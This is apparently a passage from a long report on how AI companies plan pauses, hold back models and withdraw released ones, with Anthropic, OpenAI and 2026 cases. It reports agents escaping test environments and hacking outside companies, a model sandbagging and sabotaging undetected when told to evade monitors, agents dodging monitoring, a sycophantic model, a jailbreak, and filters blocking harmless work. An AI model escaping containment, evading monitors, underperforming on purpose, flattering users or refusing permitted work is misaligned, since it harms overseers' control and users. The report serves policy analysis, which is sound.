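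An AI company's main goal might be to finish its safeguards on time, with a pause as the backup. Staff who know the company could pause comfortably might work less urgently on the safeguards. But this would matter less than it did in the experiments, because a company that finishes late but pauses properly has mainly lost time. The usual advice for avoiding the problem suits AI companies badly. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin suggests waiting to make a backup plan until you have done everything you can towards the main goal. A company that did this would start planning its pause at about the time it needed to pause.

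None of these experiments studied companies. A person who makes a backup plan has to keep both plans in mind, whereas a company can have one team build the safeguards and another plan the pause. A company also has a board, competitors and reporters to remind it that it hasn't yet done what it announced. So both psychological effects may be weaker in companies.

But competition between a firm's teams for the same people and money can also cause crowding out. For example, Anthropic used to require testing every three months, and by its own account these frequent tests displaced more thorough ones. In that case, a safety promise displaced other safety work, though not planning for a pause.

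### What Anthropic's deadlines produced

The best evidence for the forcing effect at an AI company is Anthropic's preparation of its ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. The safeguards were meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic said that the need to meet its own standard led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It also exempted trusted users from these filters, paid outsiders to find ways around them, and strengthened its security.

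Anthropic counts this as one of the policy's successes. It had hoped the policy would act as an "internal forcing function" by requiring safeguards before new models could launch, so that a growing workforce would treat the safeguards as important. It also judged the burden on its operations reasonable.

This is the company's own judgement, and it can't show what Anthropic would have built without a policy. However, before meeting the standard, several of its teams had said they needed to hire quickly to do so, which is better evidence than a judgement made afterwards. A deadline can also create pressure to weaken the standard. In the same month, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet, whether or not its reasons were good.

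Anthropic had promised to define each safety level's tests in advance, so it would soon have needed tests for ASL-4. On 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped that promise. Anthropic wrote that keeping it would "add unnecessary complexity", and committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The company was still planning ahead. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons, and gave more detail on the safeguards that automated AI research would require. But it removed the deadline for deciding how to recognise the next level just before it was due, and a deadline can force planning only if the company leaves it in place.

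Since February 2026, Anthropic has tried to keep the forcing effect by relying on the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap instead of the threat of a pause. These goals include much of the security, record-keeping and testing work it promises at its automated-research threshold, and proposals for government policies that become stricter as the risk grows. Anthropic says such work needs cooperation across the company and can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities, so people might otherwise neglect it.

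Anthropic's Roadmap goals aren't binding. The company may change them, though it "will strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. It also grades its own progress, as the chemical companies did. But Anthropic publishes its goals, shows them to all its full-time employees, and must discuss any failure to meet them in its regular Risk Reports. That gives outsiders more information than a chemical company's self-assessment did. It's unclear whether this forces as much work as the old threat to withhold a model, because Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard before it could launch a product, while missing a Roadmap goal generally doesn't block a launch.

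### Preparing to continue and preparing to stop

The ASL-3 safeguards were a way to avoid a pause. A company that promises to stop unless its safeguards are ready has a strong incentive to finish them and much less reason to rehearse stopping. The more it expects the safeguards to succeed, the less useful a rehearsal will seem. The pressure to finish safeguards could therefore contribute to displacing plans for a pause.

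A plan for stopping would need to cover at least four things:

- which staff halt the work, and what everyone else does meanwhile
- whether the company leaves its chips idle or gives them to safety research
- what it tells customers who were expecting a new model
- what it must show before it resumes.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy outlines only the last of these, in Appendix A's conditions for ending a delay. The policy has no plan for staff or chips during a pause and no procedure for telling customers. It makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring the policy has enough resources and for checking major contracts against it. The contract checks could be useful, since a contract promising a new model by a fixed date would make a pause more expensive.

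Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included more commitments to plan for a pause. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause, and to keep its partners supplied with the models they already used. In October 2024, it promised to write procedures for pausing training and to run exercises. Version 3.4 contains none of these promises. Anthropic promised the most planning when its thresholds were firmest, and it dropped those commitments from the policy along with its firm promise to pause. This history doesn't suggest that thresholds simply crowd out planning. However, the promises don't show that Anthropic actually made the plans, and it may still run such exercises privately.

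Other companies' published promises are no more detailed, although OpenAI's commitment to halt at its Critical level includes a restart condition. The wording on halting that SaferAI's researchers quoted from OpenAI, Meta and xAI covers when development would stop, but not who would stop it, what would happen to the chips, or what customers would be told. These companies may also have private plans, and some details of an emergency procedure are better kept secret.

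A more generous reading is that the frameworks are unfinished. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares if-then commitments to the rough first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He thinks waiting for mature risk management could take decades. He would prefer critics to ask how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list their open questions and eventually resolve them. Anthropic has revised its framework often, eight times in under three years, but the revisions have removed detail about how to carry out a pause.

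Even if thresholds do crowd out planning, they could still make a company safer overall. Suppose that without a threshold a company has a 50% chance of finishing its safeguards in time and, independently, a 40% chance of having a workable plan to pause. It is in serious trouble if it has neither, and the probability of that is

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

Now suppose that publishing a threshold raises the first chance to 80% but halves the second to 20%. The probability of having neither becomes

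0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.

With these invented numbers, the company is safer, although its planning has become worse. But if its safeguards are late, the chance that it has no plan is now 80% instead of 60%. Outsiders would see that the safeguards were usually ready, and wouldn't learn how poorly the company had prepared to stop until the first time they were late.

To measure whether thresholds crowd out planning, researchers would need to know how much time and money companies spent on planning for a pause before and after they published a threshold. Clarke points out that airline pilots and nuclear plant operators practise for emergencies in simulators. An AI company could test its plans in a similar way, by telling staff without warning that a model had crossed a threshold and timing how long they took to halt a practice training run. Without such drills, the best evidence comes from real pauses,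 when a company has to stop whether or not it has prepared.

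## What has led AI companies to pause training or hold back models?

Security incidents and leaders' own judgement have stopped more work than published thresholds have. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced six decisions to pause work or hold models back. One followed a threshold the company had already published. Two followed incidents in which AI agents got past the barriers around them. In the other three, the company judged that a model or its safeguards weren't yet good enough. These weren't the only such decisions that year, but they vary enough to show what companies do when they stop.

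| Decision | What set it off | Did a published rule require it? | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models (announced 18 August) | Its agents broke into another company's systems | No | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra and slows its release (7 August) | Tests could not rule out the Critical level | Yes, but the rule called for a halt to development | Released after 27 days | Each activity had to meet new security controls |
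| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its frontier models (20 September) | A research model gained limited internet access | At most for the affected run | 11 days | Repairs, after agents had tried to break out |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal safety tests | Unclear | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model (November) | Leaders raised the standard for starting | Unclear | At least six weeks | Leaders satisfied with progress |
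| Anthropic postpones some general releases and limits internal use of one model (November) | Leaders judged the models or safeguards not ready | Unclear | Until the condition is met | Better detection of misuse, and more testing |

### The summer pause at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

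OpenAI responded in stages, which it described in an 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job to decide what could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, while staff strengthened the barriers around its research systems and monitored more of what the models did. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

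No published rule required this. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must check the information and review its safeguards if it has reasonable evidence that they aren't working. That review could lead to a pause, but OpenAI had not promised one.

OpenAI stopped the first work immediately after the hack, before it had reached any finding about Astra, its next major model. It was reluctant to name the hack as the cause, telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also citing early evidence about Astra's abilities. But on 1 September, it described the two weeks as a pause after the incident to strengthen its training systems.

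Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI didn't say when the two weeks began or ended, or list the runs it had stopped. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing time to investigate the hack, but that estimate excludes the cost of delaying its research. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

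### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra is the clearest test so far of a written threshold, because OpenAI had published both the finding that would trigger it and the required response almost 16 months earlier. Under the April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

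For a model at this level, OpenAI's policy was to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Because the standards only had to be "specified", OpenAI could lift the halt by writing down which safeguards would be enough, before building them. A separate clause required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during any further development.

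On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet a new set of security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. The rest of Astra's development could continue.

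By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but staff had yet to move "a significant number of workloads" to better-protected systems. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

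OpenAI can argue that it followed its rule as written. On 7 August it could not rule out the Critical level, but it had not confirmed it either. The framework calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level, but the instruction to halt appears beside the definition of models that have already reached it. OpenAI had written its new requirements by the time it confirmed the level, so on this reading it never had to halt.

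Most readers would have expected "halt further development" to require more. Forlini took it to mean that OpenAI had committed to pausing the model's development at the threshold, to give itself time to work out further safeguards. The narrow reading also lets a company keep training for longer by taking longer to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it need not halt while it is unsure.

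OpenAI therefore reinterpreted the rule to require a halt to each activity until that activity met the new controls, rather than a halt for the whole model. It did not change the rule's text before release, and it did not explain the new interpretation. None of the four posts it published about Astra between 7 August and 3 September mentioned the instruction to halt.

The substitute may have been a better rule than a complete halt, which could have stopped the training that taught Astra to refuse harmful requests and the tests that measured its abilities. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the protected systems first, and a sensible drafter might well have required that. But OpenAI chose this version after its test results had caused alarm, when a valuable model was close to release. The case for precommitment is that companies judge badly in that situation.

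### Was OpenAI ready for the threshold?

The episode is also some evidence that OpenAI had not planned far enough ahead for its Critical threshold. In April 2025 the company wrote of the Critical level that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model". In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, which gave it about six months' warning. OpenAI had not published the update when Astra arrived. It defined its stronger security requirements during the weeks after the hack, and Constantin did not report the rewriting of the framework until after the company had concluded that Astra might be Critical.

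OpenAI did better at recognising that Astra had crossed the threshold. It had room to delay, because the definition left someone to decide how many systems count as "many". Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

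OpenAI published its doubts within a day and later confirmed the level, although it could have used the excuse that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems. This may have been easier because the announcement also advertised Astra's power, and because the halt, as OpenAI applied it, turned out to be mild.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards justified a release. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also built a simulation, based on the Hugging Face hack, in which models could attack the systems around them instead of solving a hard task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

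Monitoring was a weaker point. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught and sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. Under the framework, the case for a Critical model's safeguards must hold up against any ability testers discover in the model to undermine them. OpenAI answered that these failures arose mainly when testers told the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol overall. This is more reassuring about ordinary use than about the test results, since a model that can underperform undetected could appear safer or less capable than it is.

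When it released Astra, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards could stop harmless work unrelated to cybersecurity.

An older version of OpenAI's framework might have prevented Astra's release. As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI used to say that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. It dropped that limit in April 2025, before it released Astra. Whether the old limit would have blocked the model depends on whether OpenAI rated the risk before or after adding safeguards.

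Outsiders did challenge the release on a different point. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an accusation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In a separate document for regulators, OpenAI had promised to rate each new model on four kinds of risk, including loss of control, but it published no such ratings for Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

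### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second pause came less than three weeks after Astra's release. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it would have begun on 20 September.

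By then OpenAI had a written rule for stopping individual runs. Since August, it had expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In September it went beyond that rule by stopping far more than the affected run. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines on the evidence it thinks a developer should assemble before continuing such runs.

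OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in several ways. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI fixed the faults before resuming. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

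This is the best evidence in the record that a pause was useful. If OpenAI had corrected the original error without pausing, it would have left the other openings in place while training models with some of the most advanced hacking abilities in existence. OpenAI went beyond fixing that error when it later decided to train frontier models without live internet access, a decision it set out in November.

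But nobody outside OpenAI appears to have approved the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. That delay was twice as long as the pause.

A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, had published findings from a pilot review they conducted earlier in 2026. They found several further weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their review did show that outsiders with access can find problems a company has missed, which makes the lack of a check before the restart more regrettable.

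### A model that missed the bar

Also in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned an October release and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for improving at staying within its authorised scope.

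If OpenAI rated the new model High or Critical, its framework prohibited a release until the safeguards were good enough, and "the bar" may refer to that rule. But it could equally mean a separate internal standard. Outsiders can hold a company only to a standard it has published, and they would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI followed a rule here or used its discretion well.

Holding back a model is also easier when a company already sells a similar one. OpenAI lost the extra revenue that a better model would have brought and gave rivals time to catch up, but its customers could still use Astra. OpenAI was still citing the decision on 18 November as an example of how it paces its releases.

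### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had raised the standards it required before training its next generation of models, and wanted more time to protect their weights from theft and make their behaviour more reliable. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei said the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or credible concern about one.

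Anthropic explained in some detail what staff would do during the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei thought typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. Smaller research projects continued.

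No published rule clearly required the delay. Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met in the same month, and its Appendix A can require a delay in two situations that depend on rivals, but Amodei cited the company's own readiness. Anthropic also decides when to restart. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei wrote that the company would wait longer if it still judged its safety and security work inadequate in January.

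The weakest part of the claim is the planned November start, which comes from Anthropic itself. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it meant to start training one, or whether the chips and data would have been ready. A company that had always expected to start in January could announce the same delay without giving anything up. The delay is probably real, because a company is unlikely to move more than 100 employees just to make an ordinary schedule look like a delay, but that figure also comes from Anthropic.

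Even the stated dates leave the length of the delay uncertain. Moving the start from 1 November to 1 January would be a delay of nearly nine weeks, while moving it from 30 November would be a delay of less than five. An evaluator who could read Anthropic's internal schedules could determine the length. The company has promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, but thezvi complains that they have received less in practice.

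Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because only a few months separate the leading American companies. He put the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the delay would use up about 11% to 23% of it if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. That is a real sacrifice for a company that worries about losing the lead, but a much smaller one than the open-ended pause Anthropic once promised.

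Anthropic also held back finished or nearly finished models. It postponed the general release of some advanced models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It separately delayed the full internal use of another model for more testing and monitoring, which a promise about public release would not have covered. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones. It didn't stop releasing models altogether, and on 9 November it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

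### Do companies stop without a binding rule?

At least two of the six decisions, and perhaps as many as five, went beyond anything the companies had published in advance. The companies gave something up by making them, and acted without an agreement that rivals would follow. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later statement in which OpenAI said that its pause in training and testing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. These decisions count against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to pause alone.

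But these pauses also benefited the companies that made them. A company risks lawsuits and lost customers if its agents break into other firms' systems, and it loses its product if thieves steal its weights. Its leaders might choose to spend time fixing such faults even if they cared only about profit. The promise that Anthropic dropped in February covered a harder case that none of the six decisions involved, in which a company would stop for as long as it took to develop adequate safeguards, mainly to protect others.

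A sceptic can add that the companies stopped briefly and on their own terms. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, though it held some runs back for longer. It continued product work during the first pause, and Anthropic announced new models in the same month as its delay. Each company also decided when to end its own stop, and each stood to lose from a longer one.

A pause of 11 days is long enough if engineers can repair the dangerous fault in that time. Its length matters less than whether they met a demanding condition before restarting. OpenAI's September pause does well by that standard because the company looked for new faults and found them. Anthropic's delay is harder to assess because its condition is that the company's own leaders be satisfied. thezvi similarly objects that Amodei makes a wider promise to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but does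 not explain how he would recognise this.

A threshold is supposed to stop a company before anyone gets hurt, whereas OpenAI stopped in July after its agents had entered other organisations' systems. Incidents may prompt faster action because they are hard to deny, especially when the victim knows about them. A worrying test result stays inside the company unless someone publishes it. Astra's case suggests that a published threshold can get such a result disclosed early, even if the company then weakens the threshold's requirements.

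The public record is also one-sided, because companies announce when they stop but rarely when they consider stopping and decide to continue. Six stops in response to seven serious warnings would show far more caution than six in response to 70. The only hint of how many warnings there have been comes from OpenAI, which has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, in a review it began after the July hack. Many of those incidents may have been minor, several may have had the same cause, and staff may have discovered some only months later. Still, only two incidents are known to have led the company to pause training.

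## Can a released AI model be withdrawn?

A developer can withdraw a released model if it still controls the computers that run the model, or if whoever controls them will follow its instructions. OpenAI took about 24 hours to undo an update to a chat model in April 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off two models worldwide on the day the US government ordered it to restrict them. Committing to a withdrawal in advance is much harder. Neither company was acting on a published threshold, and neither company's current safety framework specifies when it would withdraw a model already in use.

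### What a developer can take back

In a hosted chat product such as ChatGPT, the developer runs the model and people reach it through a website or app. The developer can replace the model for everyone without users having to install anything.

Other companies build programs that send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). The developer can close the API quickly, but those programs then fail or have to switch to another model. After Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to search their sales tools, customer systems and coding software for anything that called the model. Some programs might call it under another name, or might have switched to it automatically when it was the newest model. Before switching to a substitute,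 a company might also have to check that the new model is compatible with its promises to customers and its industry's rules.

Some cloud companies also sell access to a developer's model through their own services, so a complete withdrawal needs their cooperation. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the first detailed plan for withdrawing released models, recommends that developers require this cooperation from any partner that has the weights. Restoring a model through partners can take longer than restoring it on the developer's own services. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave a date for the model's return to its own services, but promised only to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's "as quickly as possible".

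Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded or stolen, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude published weights from their plan. As a partial remedy, they suggest that cloud companies, which own most of the computing power needed to serve a large model to many people, could refuse to run a dangerous one. That might stop a popular service, but not someone with their own chips who needs the model for a single attack.

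### From a limit on users to a shutdown

A company can usually restrict a model without removing it entirely. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction that a company can combine.

| Restriction | Examples |
|---|---|
| On users | Ban people who misuse the model, or keep access only for an approved list |
| On frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| On features | Filter out dangerous answers, or shorten the text the model can take in |
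| On uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut its power or delete it |

Rolling back to an earlier version is milder than a shutdown, because users keep a working service and lose only what the newer version added.

Narrow restrictions harm customers less, but they work only if the company understands the danger. In one of the plan's invented scenarios, a developer raises its hourly limit on requests, making it practical to run the model as an agent for long periods. Journalists then discover that agents built on the model are destabilising a small country's government. The developer knows what changed, so it restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services.

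In another scenario, a rival's model leaks, and people use it to defeat a developer's filters faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers limiting access to approved customers. But attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue their attacks, so the developer removes the model completely.

### Preparing for a withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues divide a withdrawal into four stages, adapted from the way computer security teams respond to break-ins.

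During *preparation*, the company works out how its model could cause a catastrophe, decides what evidence would prompt a restriction, and gives each member of a response team a job. One example of such evidence is a clear sign that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. In that case, the company would call an emergency meeting and leave the model available only to customers for whom losing it would be unsafe. Everyone else would go back to the previous model until the company had fixed the problem.

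Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, because people find ways to make it more capable after release. Staff retest the model, check its inputs and outputs, and follow reports from users and the press. When an alarm goes off, they must decide whether the cause is a real incident, an approved test or an error. Too many false alarms could lead them to dismiss a real emergency.

In the *execution* stage, staff alert the authorities, judge how serious the incident is, and try to contain it before repairing the cause. In the pathogen case, closing the user's account might contain the incident. If the user has already circulated the design, it is too late to contain that incident, but wider restrictions could still prevent another. Repairing the model so that it no longer gives such help may take much longer.

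*Recovery* includes deciding whether to redeploy the model. The plan calls for extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders, and for "an extremely high bar" if the model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe.

Much of this has to be ready before release. Customers need a **fallback** if the model is withdrawn, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. The developer needs to know which customers to warn first, for example a mental health service before a hobbyist. Its contracts must let it restrict the model, and should exempt emergencies from any guarantee of continuous service. Otherwise the developer will be under pressure to bring back a dangerous model to avoid breaching them.

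Somebody must also have authority to shut a model down at night. In the plan's third scenario, a model starts giving irrelevant answers between 1 and 2 a.m. because one copy of it is secretly using other copies' computing power. The share of answers that users mark as unsatisfactory passes a preset limit of 3%, and the system automatically cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody is hacking the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking them.

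Like the automatic share sales in the Konstanz experiment, the automatic limit in this story takes effect unless somebody intervenes. O'Brien and colleagues don't specify how companies should divide authority between people, but they cite Toyota's practice of letting any production worker stop the line. In a 2024 follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, the same group largely keeps the plan and again calls for thresholds and continuous logging.

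### GPT-4o leaves twice

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. It completed the change for free users first, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The faulty update had been fully available for about four days.

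OpenAI withdrew this model quickly and fairly easily because it still had the earlier version, which users had been content with a few days before. But a threshold based on OpenAI's existing tests would not have triggered the withdrawal, since the model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release. It discovered how serious the fault was by watching how people used the model and reading their complaints.

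The second removal came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT the same day. It had nothing to do with safety. The removal was a big surprise to Willison (2025), who wrote about it in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Many users were upset. One, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, wrote that the model had helped them through "anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life".

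OpenAI soon reversed its removal of GPT-4o, although reports differ on when. Business Today's *OpenAI GPT-5 model faces backlash, company brings back legacy models for customers* (2025) reports that the model returned for paying subscribers one day after its removal, while Platformer reports that Altman promised to bring it back on Sunday 10 August. Subscribers at first had to change a setting to find it. Altman announced a fuller return on Tuesday 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), so paying users were without easy access for about five days. He admitted that removing older models so abruptly had been "a mistake" (quoted in *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*) and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

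OpenAI was more careful the next time and gave users 15 days' notice. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but that would be at least 500,000 people if ChatGPT still had at least the 500 million users that Neowin reported in April 2025. Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

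After GPT-4o's April rollback, OpenAI named emotional over-reliance as one of the safety concerns that a sycophantic model could raise. GPT-4o's history suggests that such reliance gives a company more reason to withdraw a model, but also makes users suffer more from the withdrawal.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a **jailbreak**. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

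At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off access for everyone.

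The stated reason was national security. The letter relied on both a law that permits temporary controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it is doubtful whether answering a prompt counts as exporting a model. No other agencies had formally reviewed the order, and a Commerce official told Congress that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

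Anthropic complied but objected, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It said new releases would essentially stop if every company had to meet that standard. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted the government's requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

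Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same attack code, including its older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company, which was defending its own product, thought the government had overreacted. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The public evidence therefore gives little support to a worldwide withdrawal, though the government may have known more than it disclosed.

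The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity.

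The new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so the restored model was slightly less useful. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Because the first letter gave no details of the security concern, Anthropic had no clear standard to meet, and the two sides had to work out the terms of the model's return while customers waited.

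### Why withdrawal is harder to promise than a pause

A company that pauses training gives up future income, but one that withdraws a model loses sales immediately, may owe refunds, and gives its customers a reason to try a rival. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that the costs grow as more people come to depend on the model. A promise to withdraw a model therefore becomes more expensive to keep as the model gains customers. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them.

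A withdrawal can also hurt people outside the company. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing Mythos 5 weakened the cyber defences of American allies. Suddenly shutting down a model that a hospital or an electricity company relies on could endanger lives. A pause in training takes nothing away from people who already use a model, so leaders can more easily justify it on uncertain evidence.

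A good fallback makes withdrawal easier to justify as well. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model in use would do 100 units of harm, and that removing it would do 20 units whether or not it was dangerous. Removing it is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that it is dangerous satisfies

100*p* > 20,

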